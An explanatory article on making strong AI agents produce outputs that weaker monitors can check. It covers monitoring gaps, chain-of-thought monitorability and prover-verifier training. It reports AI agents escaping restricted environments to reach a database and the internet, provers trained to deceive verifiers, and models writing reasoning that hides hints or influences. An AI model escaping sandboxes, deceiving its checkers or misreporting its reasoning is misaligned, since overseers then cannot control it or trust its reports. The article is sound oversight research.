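# Requiring AI models to produce outputs that weaker overseers can check

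## A strong model, a weaker overseer and the gap between them

A legibility requirement allows an AI model to produce only work that a less capable overseer can check. The work may be reasoning, code or an action on an outside system, and the overseer may be a person, a smaller model or ordinary software. AI safety researchers are interested in such rules because AI companies now run models that work faster than anyone can read and sometimes do things nobody asked for. A developer can try to improve the overseer. It can also reject whatever the overseer cannot follow, but the model may then do less or work more slowly.

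Suppose a company lets an AI system change its software. An engineer asks the system to speed up the program that computes customers' invoices. The system reads the code, rewrites parts of it, runs the tests and submits the result. A smaller, cheaper model reads every submitted change, and four engineers read whatever it flags. AI developers work in a similar way. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, who say that such systems write a growing share of the code inside the leading laboratories, with light human oversight between steps.

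### Agents, rewards and monitors

The system in the example is a language model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. By itself it only writes, but it becomes an agent when other software gives it tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a test. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

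Current models usually write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The invoice agent might note there that the program reloads the tax table for every customer and that loading it once would be enough. An overseer who reads the note learns what the change is for, and may also catch an intention that isn't visible in the change itself. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading this text can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended more investment in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

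Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. If the grader gives a high score whenever the software's tests pass, an agent that weakens the tests scores as well as one that repairs the software. Engineers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026, which The Indian Express summarised in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, treat avoiding rewards that can be exploited this way as a first line of defence. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that more training that rewards only outcomes may push chains of thought away from language that people can read, since no part of the reward depends on readability.

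A monitor is an automated overseer that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It can let a bad change through (a missed case) or flag a good one (a false alarm), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the invoice agent submits 1,000 changes a week, 10 of them harmful, and a smaller model monitors it. At one setting the monitor flags 7 of the 10, plus 5% of the harmless changes, so the engineers have about 57 changes to read and 3 harmful ones go live. If the company makes the monitor sensitive enough to catch 9 of the 10, it may also flag 20% of the harmless changes. The engineers then have more than 200 changes to read, and will read each less carefully.

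The monitoring gap is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that an overseer misses only because the agent is more capable than the overseer. If an overseer would catch 9 in 10 harmful outputs from an agent of its own level but catches 7 in 10 from a stronger agent, the gap is 2 in 10. A legibility requirement is meant to shrink this gap without making the overseer more capable.

### Why the overseer is often the weaker party

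Developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) add that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. Somebody then has to check that these monitors can be trusted, so they include the trustworthiness of monitors in their list of claims for outside evaluators to test.

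Good conduct is hardest to establish in the strongest models. An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose developer cannot establish that it will behave well. Testing is not enough to establish this. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that more capable models are better at spotting what is artificial about a test. As a result, tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. In one OpenAI study, models prone to guessing a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. An older or smaller model has a longer record, and it can do less damage if that record is misleading. A developer who wants a monitor it can trust therefore has a reason to pick one that is weaker than the agent.

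Another reason is the computing that monitoring requires. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. It did so by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. This greatly reduces the overhead, but anything the weaker check misses does not reach the stronger one.

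Human reviewers are slower still. In June 2026 staff at Anthropic were reading roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week, according to Help Net Security, and a monitor's risk score could arrive after engineers had merged the change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in training, too, people review only part of what automated systems flag. When engineers do open a change, it comes with the agent's own explanation, and reviewers tend to accept the intent stated there. Reviewers may also get worse at the job over the years. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum article, argues that people stay competent to oversee work by doing it, and that AI now does that work. If this is right, the engineers at the invoice company, who no longer write invoice code, will understand it less well each year.

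### Monitoring in late 2026

OpenAI described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company uses overlapping layers of protection, so that one can fail without leading to harm, and changes how much it relies on each as a model moves from research into use. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach. It believes frontier models should be trained without any live internet access. Once employees or customers use a model for practical work, the model gets wider access, and alignment and controls in the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

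An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 prompted many of these measures. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*).

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the steps of the expanded monitoring. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI accepts false alarms at this stage to miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use in the flagged cases and in a random 5% of the others. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can write and run its own code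 to examine the evidence. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the work most like the invoice example. It skips the classifiers and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

Monitoring can catch a problem quickly. According to The Tribune, in September 2026 a model got onto the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But a monitor needs little understanding of a model's work to see that an internet connection should not be there. A line in the rewritten invoice code that lets an outsider read customers' accounts is harder to recognize, because it can look like an honest mistake or like ordinary code. The September alarm is weak evidence about how often a monitor would find such a line.

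These systems depend on monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. Both definitions cover mistakes as well as misconduct. Under both, monitorability also depends on the monitor, since a better one finds more in the same evidence.

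### Why oversight may get harder

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities about how long present oversight methods will keep working. They concluded that oversight now depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, many of which are likely to erode. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

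The chain of thought is currently the most informative signal, but overseers would lose it if developers moved to models that reason in their internal state and write nothing down. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which is adequate where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Tests before release lose value as models learn to recognise them and adjust their behaviour. Today's agents also keep their notes and exchange messages in text, but later ones might store memories as lists of numbers that no one can read. Methods that examine a model's internals could make up for some of these losses, but Taylor and colleagues judge that they are not yet mature enough.

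These are forecasts by well-placed experts, who disagreed about whether reasoning without text will take over and whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm. In the report, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance of happening before AI fully automates AI research. UK AISI's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, also acknowledges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that its own tests since then had shown several of the relevant properties weakening.

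In a personal comment on the report, Jordan Taylor names growing capability as the dominant problem, ahead of any particular way evidence might be lost, because more capable models get better at subverting oversight and take on tasks that people find harder to understand. If that is right, preserving today's evidence will not be enough, since an overseer could have all of an agent's reasoning and code and still not be able to follow them.

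### Strengthening the overseer or constraining the model

A developer can respond by improving the overseer. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it gets more computing time to think. Access to the agent's chain of thought improves the results further and increases the benefit of extra computing time. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helps. The last two improvements work only if the agent's text is readable and bears some relation to what it is doing.

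The other response is to constrain the strong model's reasoning, output or actions. The company in the example could require the agent to reason in plain language that its engineers can follow. It could accept code only in small pieces, in a simplified programming language, or with a proof that a program can check. It could also limit the agent to a fixed set of operations, such as renaming a function or adding a test, instead of allowing arbitrary commands. A sandbox limits how far a bad change can spread, but it doesn't make the change easier to check, because an agent confined to the invoice program can still submit a version that nobody understands.

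Srikumar and Nguyen object to relying on constraints alone, because constraints require the developer to predict failures, while monitoring is meant to catch the failures no one predicted. This objection is stronger against a list of forbidden acts than against a rule about the form of outputs, which leaves the judgement to the overseer and is meant only to make that judgement possible. But readable steps can still serve a bad purpose. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, for *When AI agents slip the leash*, that current monitors are particularly likely to miss an agent that uses an authorised tool for an unintended purpose, or one that makes slow, persistent attempts, none of which looks dramatic. An agent could do either through steps that are each permitted and easy to read.

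Constraints can also reduce capability, because the rules may exclude the fastest invoice program. The size of the loss depends on what the rules allow, and therefore on whether they are written for the smaller model or the engineers. The smaller model might be able to check a long, repetitive change that the engineers would lose patience with, but fail on a short one that any of them would understand immediately.

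## What "legible" means and how it is measured

An output is legible to an overseer who can follow it well enough to spot any errors. A rule that every change must be legible is incomplete unless it specifies the overseer, because the invoice company's engineers and its smaller model can each follow some changes that the other cannot. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and gives courts' written explanations of their decisions as an example.

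Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found that some call a text legible if a person can read and follow it, and others if an AI judge finds no meaningless passages in it. A text can pass both tests and still contain a mistake that every reader misses.

### Opaque code and fluent mistakes

Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short piece of code adapted from a bitonic sorter, an algorithm that sorts a list by making many comparisons in parallel. The code is efficient, but readers can't easily tell that it sorts anything.

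A program can check such code without anyone understanding it. A bitonic sorter compares the same positions in the same order whatever the list contains, and swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. Mathematicians have proved that a fixed series of such steps sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For lists of 16 items, a program can therefore check that the sorter always works by trying all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones. The company would still need to know that the code only compares and swaps items, and doesn't, for example, copy customers' names to a file. A computer can also verify every step of a mathematical proof even if no one can explain why the proof as a whole works.

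An overseer understands an output if it can say why the output works and what would happen if the problem changed slightly. An overseer can understand an output without being able to check it. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to send invoices a day earlier because customers will then pay a day earlier. The engineers fully understand the proposal, but they cannot tell from reading it whether customers will pay earlier.

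A solution can also read smoothly and be wrong in one place. Suppose a customer paid £80 after a 20% discount and the agent must work out the original price. It writes that the discount took off 20%, so adding 20% back gives 80 × 1.2 = £96. The multiplication is right, but the original price was £100, because the discount was 20% of the original price, not of £80. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions, and the later ones had flaws of this kind, such as a single wrong translation of words into an equation. These solutions are readable, but they are legible only to a reader who would catch the mistake.

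### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found several paths running in parallel. One estimates the sum, another computes the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

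That explanation is legible and anyone can check it, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't reflect what led the model to its output. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same point about reasoning text in general, which can be a valid proof without being the computation the model performed. The lack of faithfulness does no harm if an overseer only needs to know whether 36 + 59 is 95.

Legibility can do harm when the answer came from a source the overseer would not trust. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave Claude a difficult trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. Its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. If the hint had been wrong, the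 derivation could have looked just as convincing.

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for faithful reasoning and illustrate them with a right triangle. Its shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, so its longest side is 13 cm and its perimeter is 30 cm.

- Each step must matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step played no part.
- The answer must depend on the written steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 without mentioning where it came from, the steps before it are not the reason for the answer.
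- The text must disclose every important cause of the answer, though not every internal operation.
- The steps must follow good standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues count all four conditions as jointly necessary, but say that the last is not strict, since a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. An overseer would want to see such a report because it shows where the model went wrong.

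Even researchers often confuse readable reasoning with faithful reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the central claims relied on treating the written reasoning as an account of what the model computed.

Reasoning can also be faithful without being legible. A model might work through a problem in German and write down exactly what it does, but an engineer who reads only English couldn't follow it. And a monitor often doesn't need full faithfulness. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the text because it can fill in that step itself.

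OpenAI considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure, so it aims for monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects what a monitor can detect. Anthropic's work supports the point about measurement. Its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

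### What a monitor can tell from the text

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures monitorability by how accurately a monitor predicts one chosen property of an agent's actions. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026), that property may concern the outcome (did the agent cheat on a coding task?), the process (did it use a certain theorem?) or an influence (did a hint change its answer?). A monitor may predict one kind of property well and another badly. It may also succeed without following the agent's work at all, as with the internet breach of September 2026.

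*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the usual score multiplies two rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and specificity is how often it doesn't flag a case that lacks the property. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

The invoice company's monitor, which caught 7 of 10 harmful changes and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, scores 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. At its more sensitive setting, where it caught 9 of 10 and flagged 20%, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The sensitive setting scores higher even though it gives the engineers more than three times as much to read. Because harmful changes are rare, a small fall in specificity adds a lot of reading, which the score doesn't measure.

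To test whether a monitor can detect an influence, researchers run the same prompt with and without the influence and compare the answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, details one such test. For each prompt, the developers collected 30 responses with the influence and 30 without. These were separate from the responses they had used to select prompts where the influence had an effect, because reusing those would have favoured prompts where chance had exaggerated the effect.

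Bürger and colleagues used this method to show that readable reasoning can leave out what an overseer most needs to know. One of their tasks is a difficult medical diagnosis from a patient's record. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses when the record contains a certain attribute, such as the patient's sex, and p₀ the share when it does not. If p₁ is larger than p₀, the attribute must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses:

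R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 45% of the time without it. Then R = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25, so the patient's sex influenced at least a quarter of the correct diagnoses. If the model's reasoning acknowledges that influence in 5% of the correct diagnoses, its monitorability score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the reasoning acknowledges it in at least a quarter of them.

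In the real experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the models' reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. In these cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so it could not have settled on the answer first and written a justification afterwards. It probably needed the text for other parts of the task, such as converting laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for, but they have not yet tested this. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites other research with a similar result, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out important factors.

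### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues give checkability a formal definition. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, scores them. For a problem x, the prover π writes the solution π(x). The function correct(x, z) is 1 if the solution z ends in the known right answer and 0 if it does not. The verifier's score v(x, z) is between 0 and 1, where 1 means full acceptance. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

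- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same model family as π, and for every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. No model of that family can get a wrong solution accepted.

(Barez and colleagues call two of their conditions for faithfulness by the same names, but they mean disclosure of causes and good reasoning.)

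Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything from a prover that is always right. Meeting both is hard because completeness requires only one helpful prover, while soundness must hold against every adversary in the family. Suppose the invoice agent solves 100 pricing problems correctly and the verifier accepts all 100 solutions. If another model of the same family can get the wrong £96 answer accepted, soundness fails, even though the verifier has made no mistake about the agent it oversees.

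Kirchner and colleagues limit the adversary to the prover's family because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. The verifier then has to withstand only the kind of model whose answers it will receive. This limit suits a developer who does not trust its model, since a badly behaved version of the model would belong to the same family. But the guarantee no longer holds when the developer switches to a stronger model, so the developer would have to test the verifier again after every upgrade.

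The definition has another gap, because correct(x, z) depends only on the final answer. Barez and colleagues describe solutions in which a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to compute the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Such a solution counts as correct, and a verifier can accept it without violating soundness. This may not matter much for a mathematics problem, but in a change to invoice software, where the reasoning explains what the code is for, a false step could hide what the engineers need to see.

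*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) objects that the completeness condition mixes up correctness with checkability. Under the original definition, a prover that gets 20 of 100 problems wrong is not checkable, even if the verifier accepts its 80 correct solutions and rejects the other 20. The paper makes correctness a separate condition, so completeness requires only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. Its soundness condition is stricter, because the verifier must reject every possible incorrect solution, regardless of its source. Separating correctness from checkability is useful for oversight because an agent that sometimes fails is much less dangerous if the overseer can tell when it has failed.

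*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on software verification, treats completeness as a property of the verifier alone, so a complete verifier accepts every acceptable program. Verus, the tool the paper uses, rejects some acceptable programs because it cannot prove that they meet their specification. It can still be complete in Kirchner and colleagues' sense if the prover learns to write programs that Verus can verify. A legibility requirement depends on this possibility. The overseer can fail to recognize some acceptable outputs, as long as the strong model can do the task with outputs the overseer can check.

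### Why practice uses weaker conditions

A language model cannot meet these conditions exactly. Kirchner and colleagues say that neither people nor models can be perfectly complete or sound in informal subjects. Nobody can fully test soundness, because that would require trying every adversary in a model family on every problem.

Verification is also limited by what the verifier knows. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the edge of its competence may reject good arguments (which violates completeness) and accept flawed ones (which violates soundness). The paper reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance, so its acceptance of an answer was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

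Researchers therefore accept high success rates and low error rates in place of guarantees. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be right with high probability and the verifier to accept most of its correct solutions. They also require the verifier to rarely accept wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks, which is a weaker condition than perfect soundness. The attacks resemble the helpful prover's solutions because the main worry is a small error that invalidates the conclusion.

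If adversaries submit 1,000 wrong solutions and the verifier accepts 20, its false acceptance rate against those adversaries is 2%. A more skilled adversary might fool it more often, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, and it becomes more informative as the attacks become more thorough. This limitation is serious when the prover is an untrusted model, because the attack that matters is the one that model would choose.

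### Asking a model to grade the reasoning

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measure how readable a model's reasoning is by default, in non-adversarial settings. They wanted a test cheap enough for developers to run before each release. A capable language model reads a chain of thought and gives it two scores from 0 to 4.

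The legibility score measures whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the text unaided. Gibberish gets 0, and so does text in a different language from the prompt. The coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. The instructions to the grader illustrate both scores with examples about a triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. In every example the model gives the correct answer, 5.

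| What the model wrote before answering | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The Pythagorean theorem and all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| A complete argument in German | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only that it must take the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| A story in which the numbers appear as clouds | 2 | 2 |
| The right argument, then an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

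The last example gets full marks because the text contains everything the reader needs, even though it ends by rejecting the right answer. Emmons and colleagues are looking for a specific danger, that models will start to reason in a form people cannot read or without writing the reasoning down, and they say that they are not measuring faithfulness.

They grade only difficult tasks, because a model may solve an easy one without its chain of thought and write a justification afterwards. They also grade only correct answers, because a model that is struggling with a task tends to write confused text, and the scores would then partly measure ability. But the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied were also difficult and correct, and the text still left out an important influence. Text with such an omission can still get a high coverage score, because a doctor could find everything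 needed for the diagnosis in it and never learn that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis.

To test the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, the legibility score fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed important steps, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high. So the grader can detect both kinds of damage and tell them apart. Real models may become unreadable in ways nobody has thought to simulate, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge their scores might then be too high.

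They applied the test to five models from 2025, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam and three other difficult collections. Legibility scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage scores ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility, and the grader mostly took off points for repetitive or convoluted text. The gaps in coverage are more worrying for an overseer. Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning never mentioned. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have scored its own reasoning too highly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar scores when used as the grader.

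These results are encouraging about the default behaviour of those five models. Emmons and colleagues meant them as a baseline for noticing later deterioration, and they advise against training on the scores because a model could then learn to please the grader. They also note that the grader's ability affects what counts as a complete explanation, since a strong grader may not notice a missing step that it can easily fill in. This is a serious problem when the overseer is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded GPT-OSS 120B at 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, and those scores may not hold for a weaker reader.

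### Giving a weak model part of the reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues test legibility by giving a weak model the beginning of a strong model's reasoning, letting it continue by itself, and recording whether it reaches the right answer. They repeat this with longer and longer beginnings. If the strong model has written out the steps a weaker one needs, the weak model should start reaching the right answer from short beginnings. Roytburg and colleagues call this property transfer utility.

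In exact terms, let f(W, p, x) be 1 if the weak model W solves problem p after reading the first x% of the reasoning, and 0 if it fails. Let μ(x) be the average of f over all problems, and then over all weak models. Roytburg and colleagues calculate μ at every 2% of the reasoning, and define first-order transfer utility as the average over these 50 points:

Transfer utility = (μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)) / 50

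The following invented example uses five points instead of 50, one weak model, and two strong models that have each solved two problems.

| Share of the reasoning shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, problem 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model A, problem 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Model B, problem 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Model B, problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

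Model A has a transfer utility of 0.7, and model B has one of 0.3. The weak model solves every problem after reading either model's complete reasoning, so a test that used only complete reasoning would not distinguish the two. Model B's reasoning may skip steps that the weak model needs, and may help only once it has almost reached the answer.

A second-order score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread over the reasoning. If h(x) is the share of cases in which the weak model first succeeds at x%, the score is the entropy of h, −Σ h(x) log h(x), divided by its maximum, which is log 50 for 50 points. It is 0 if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if the first successes are spread evenly over all the points. Models A and B both score log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43, because each has two first successes, at different points. A model that always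 gives away the answer in its first sentence would score low, but the score doesn't reward early help as such.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on three datasets: 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). They calculated transfer utility from reasoning that led to a correct answer. The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

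More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed, and 0 that they were unrelated). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, with 81% of its answers correct, but it ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the same model almost full marks. The two studies used partly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that reasoning can satisfy a strong reader while giving a weak one little help.

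Among these models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower transfer utility, but there were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was almost exactly as accurate and came third in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues give a narrow range for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated it by resampling the reasoning of the same 12 models, so it is weak evidence of whether another 12 models would show the same pattern.

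Length explains part of the ranking. Models that wrote more had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens (words or parts of words) on average and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and came second. After Roytburg and colleagues removed the effect of length, accuracy and transfer utility still correlated at −0.37, so length does not account for the main result.

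The weak model might also succeed because the reasoning states the answer early. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues excluded every beginning of the reasoning that already contained the answer. The new ranking agreed well with the old one on average (0.84). But Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on mathematics and from second to ninth on science, so some of its apparent legibility came from stating the answer early. GPT-OSS-120B came last on both subjects in the new ranking, so its low rank does not depend on early answers.

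### Does transfer utility predict what a monitor catches?

A model that can continue a piece of reasoning may not be able to find a mistake in it, so Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models complete pieces of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and asked them whether each was fully correct. Some of the errors occurred naturally, on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into correct reasoning and carried it through to a wrong answer.

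They measured precision, the share of flagged reasoning that is wrong, and recall, also called sensitivity. Low precision means many false alarms, while low recall means many missed errors, the problem that matters for the monitoring gap.

On mathematics, transfer utility correlated strongly with Phi-3-Mini's precision across the strong models, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. The correlation with recall was weaker but still clear, at 0.62 and 0.71. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. With length taken into account, the correlation with precision was still 0.84 for planted errors but fell to 0.48 for natural ones, which are closer to what a real monitor would face.

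Results also depend on the choice of monitor. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at detecting planted mathematical errors, and its recall was lower for the models with higher transfer utility. It may be too weak for the task, in which case clearer reasoning from the strong model cannot make up for the monitor's lack of ability.

On planted errors in the logic puzzles, Phi-3-Mini's precision again rose with transfer utility (0.82), but its recall did not (−0.32, which could easily be chance). Clearer reasoning came with fewer false alarms, but there was no sign that the monitor missed fewer errors. On the science questions, Roytburg and colleagues found no relationship after accounting for length. They suggest that a weak monitor can recheck a line of algebra from the page but cannot work out whether a fact about chemistry is true. Phi-3-Mini was only slightly better than chance at judging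 the science answers, so there was little for transfer utility to predict.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested three reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training. Among correct answers, the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility. Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to raise transfer utility, and a developer who wants reasoning that a weak model can use will probably have to reward it deliberately.

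These results are correlations, and Roytburg and colleagues say they have not shown that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor. They say something else about the models might explain both. None of the strong models tried to fool the monitor, so the experiment did not test soundness. A better test would be to train a strong model to write for a weak reader, train another to deceive that reader, and count how often the reader accepts a wrong solution.

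## Training a strong model to write solutions a weaker one can check

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model both to write solutions that a small, weaker model could check and to write solutions that would deceive it. At the same time, they trained the small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then tested whether people also found the strong model's solutions easier to judge, although the training had used no human judgments of clarity.

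### A prover that nobody trusts

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the idea for this training from complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. Theorists imagine a powerful prover that nobody trusts and a verifier that is trustworthy but weak. For example, the prover might claim that a salesman can visit fifty towns by a route shorter than 1,000 km. Finding such a route could take the verifier far too long, but if the prover sends one, the verifier only has to add up the distances.

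Anil and colleagues wanted neural networks to learn the verifier's checks, which theorists usually write themselves. In their game, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong, so it has reason to help when the right answer is yes and to deceive when the right answer is no. The verifier does best if it relies only on messages it can check.

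In one of their toy tasks, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to classify whether the plus was blue. It could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a position to check. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus when there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

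A verifier can score well in training without checking anything if it learns to recognise a pattern in how the prover argues for false claims. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues stopped training the verifier but kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, accepted all of them.

The result of the game depends on which player chooses its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit any message that carries information about the answer, so the prover does best to send messages that carry none. If the verifier receives the question before choosing its rule, it can choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, and learn nothing about checking. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring the prover and the prover gaining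 nothing by sending useful messages.

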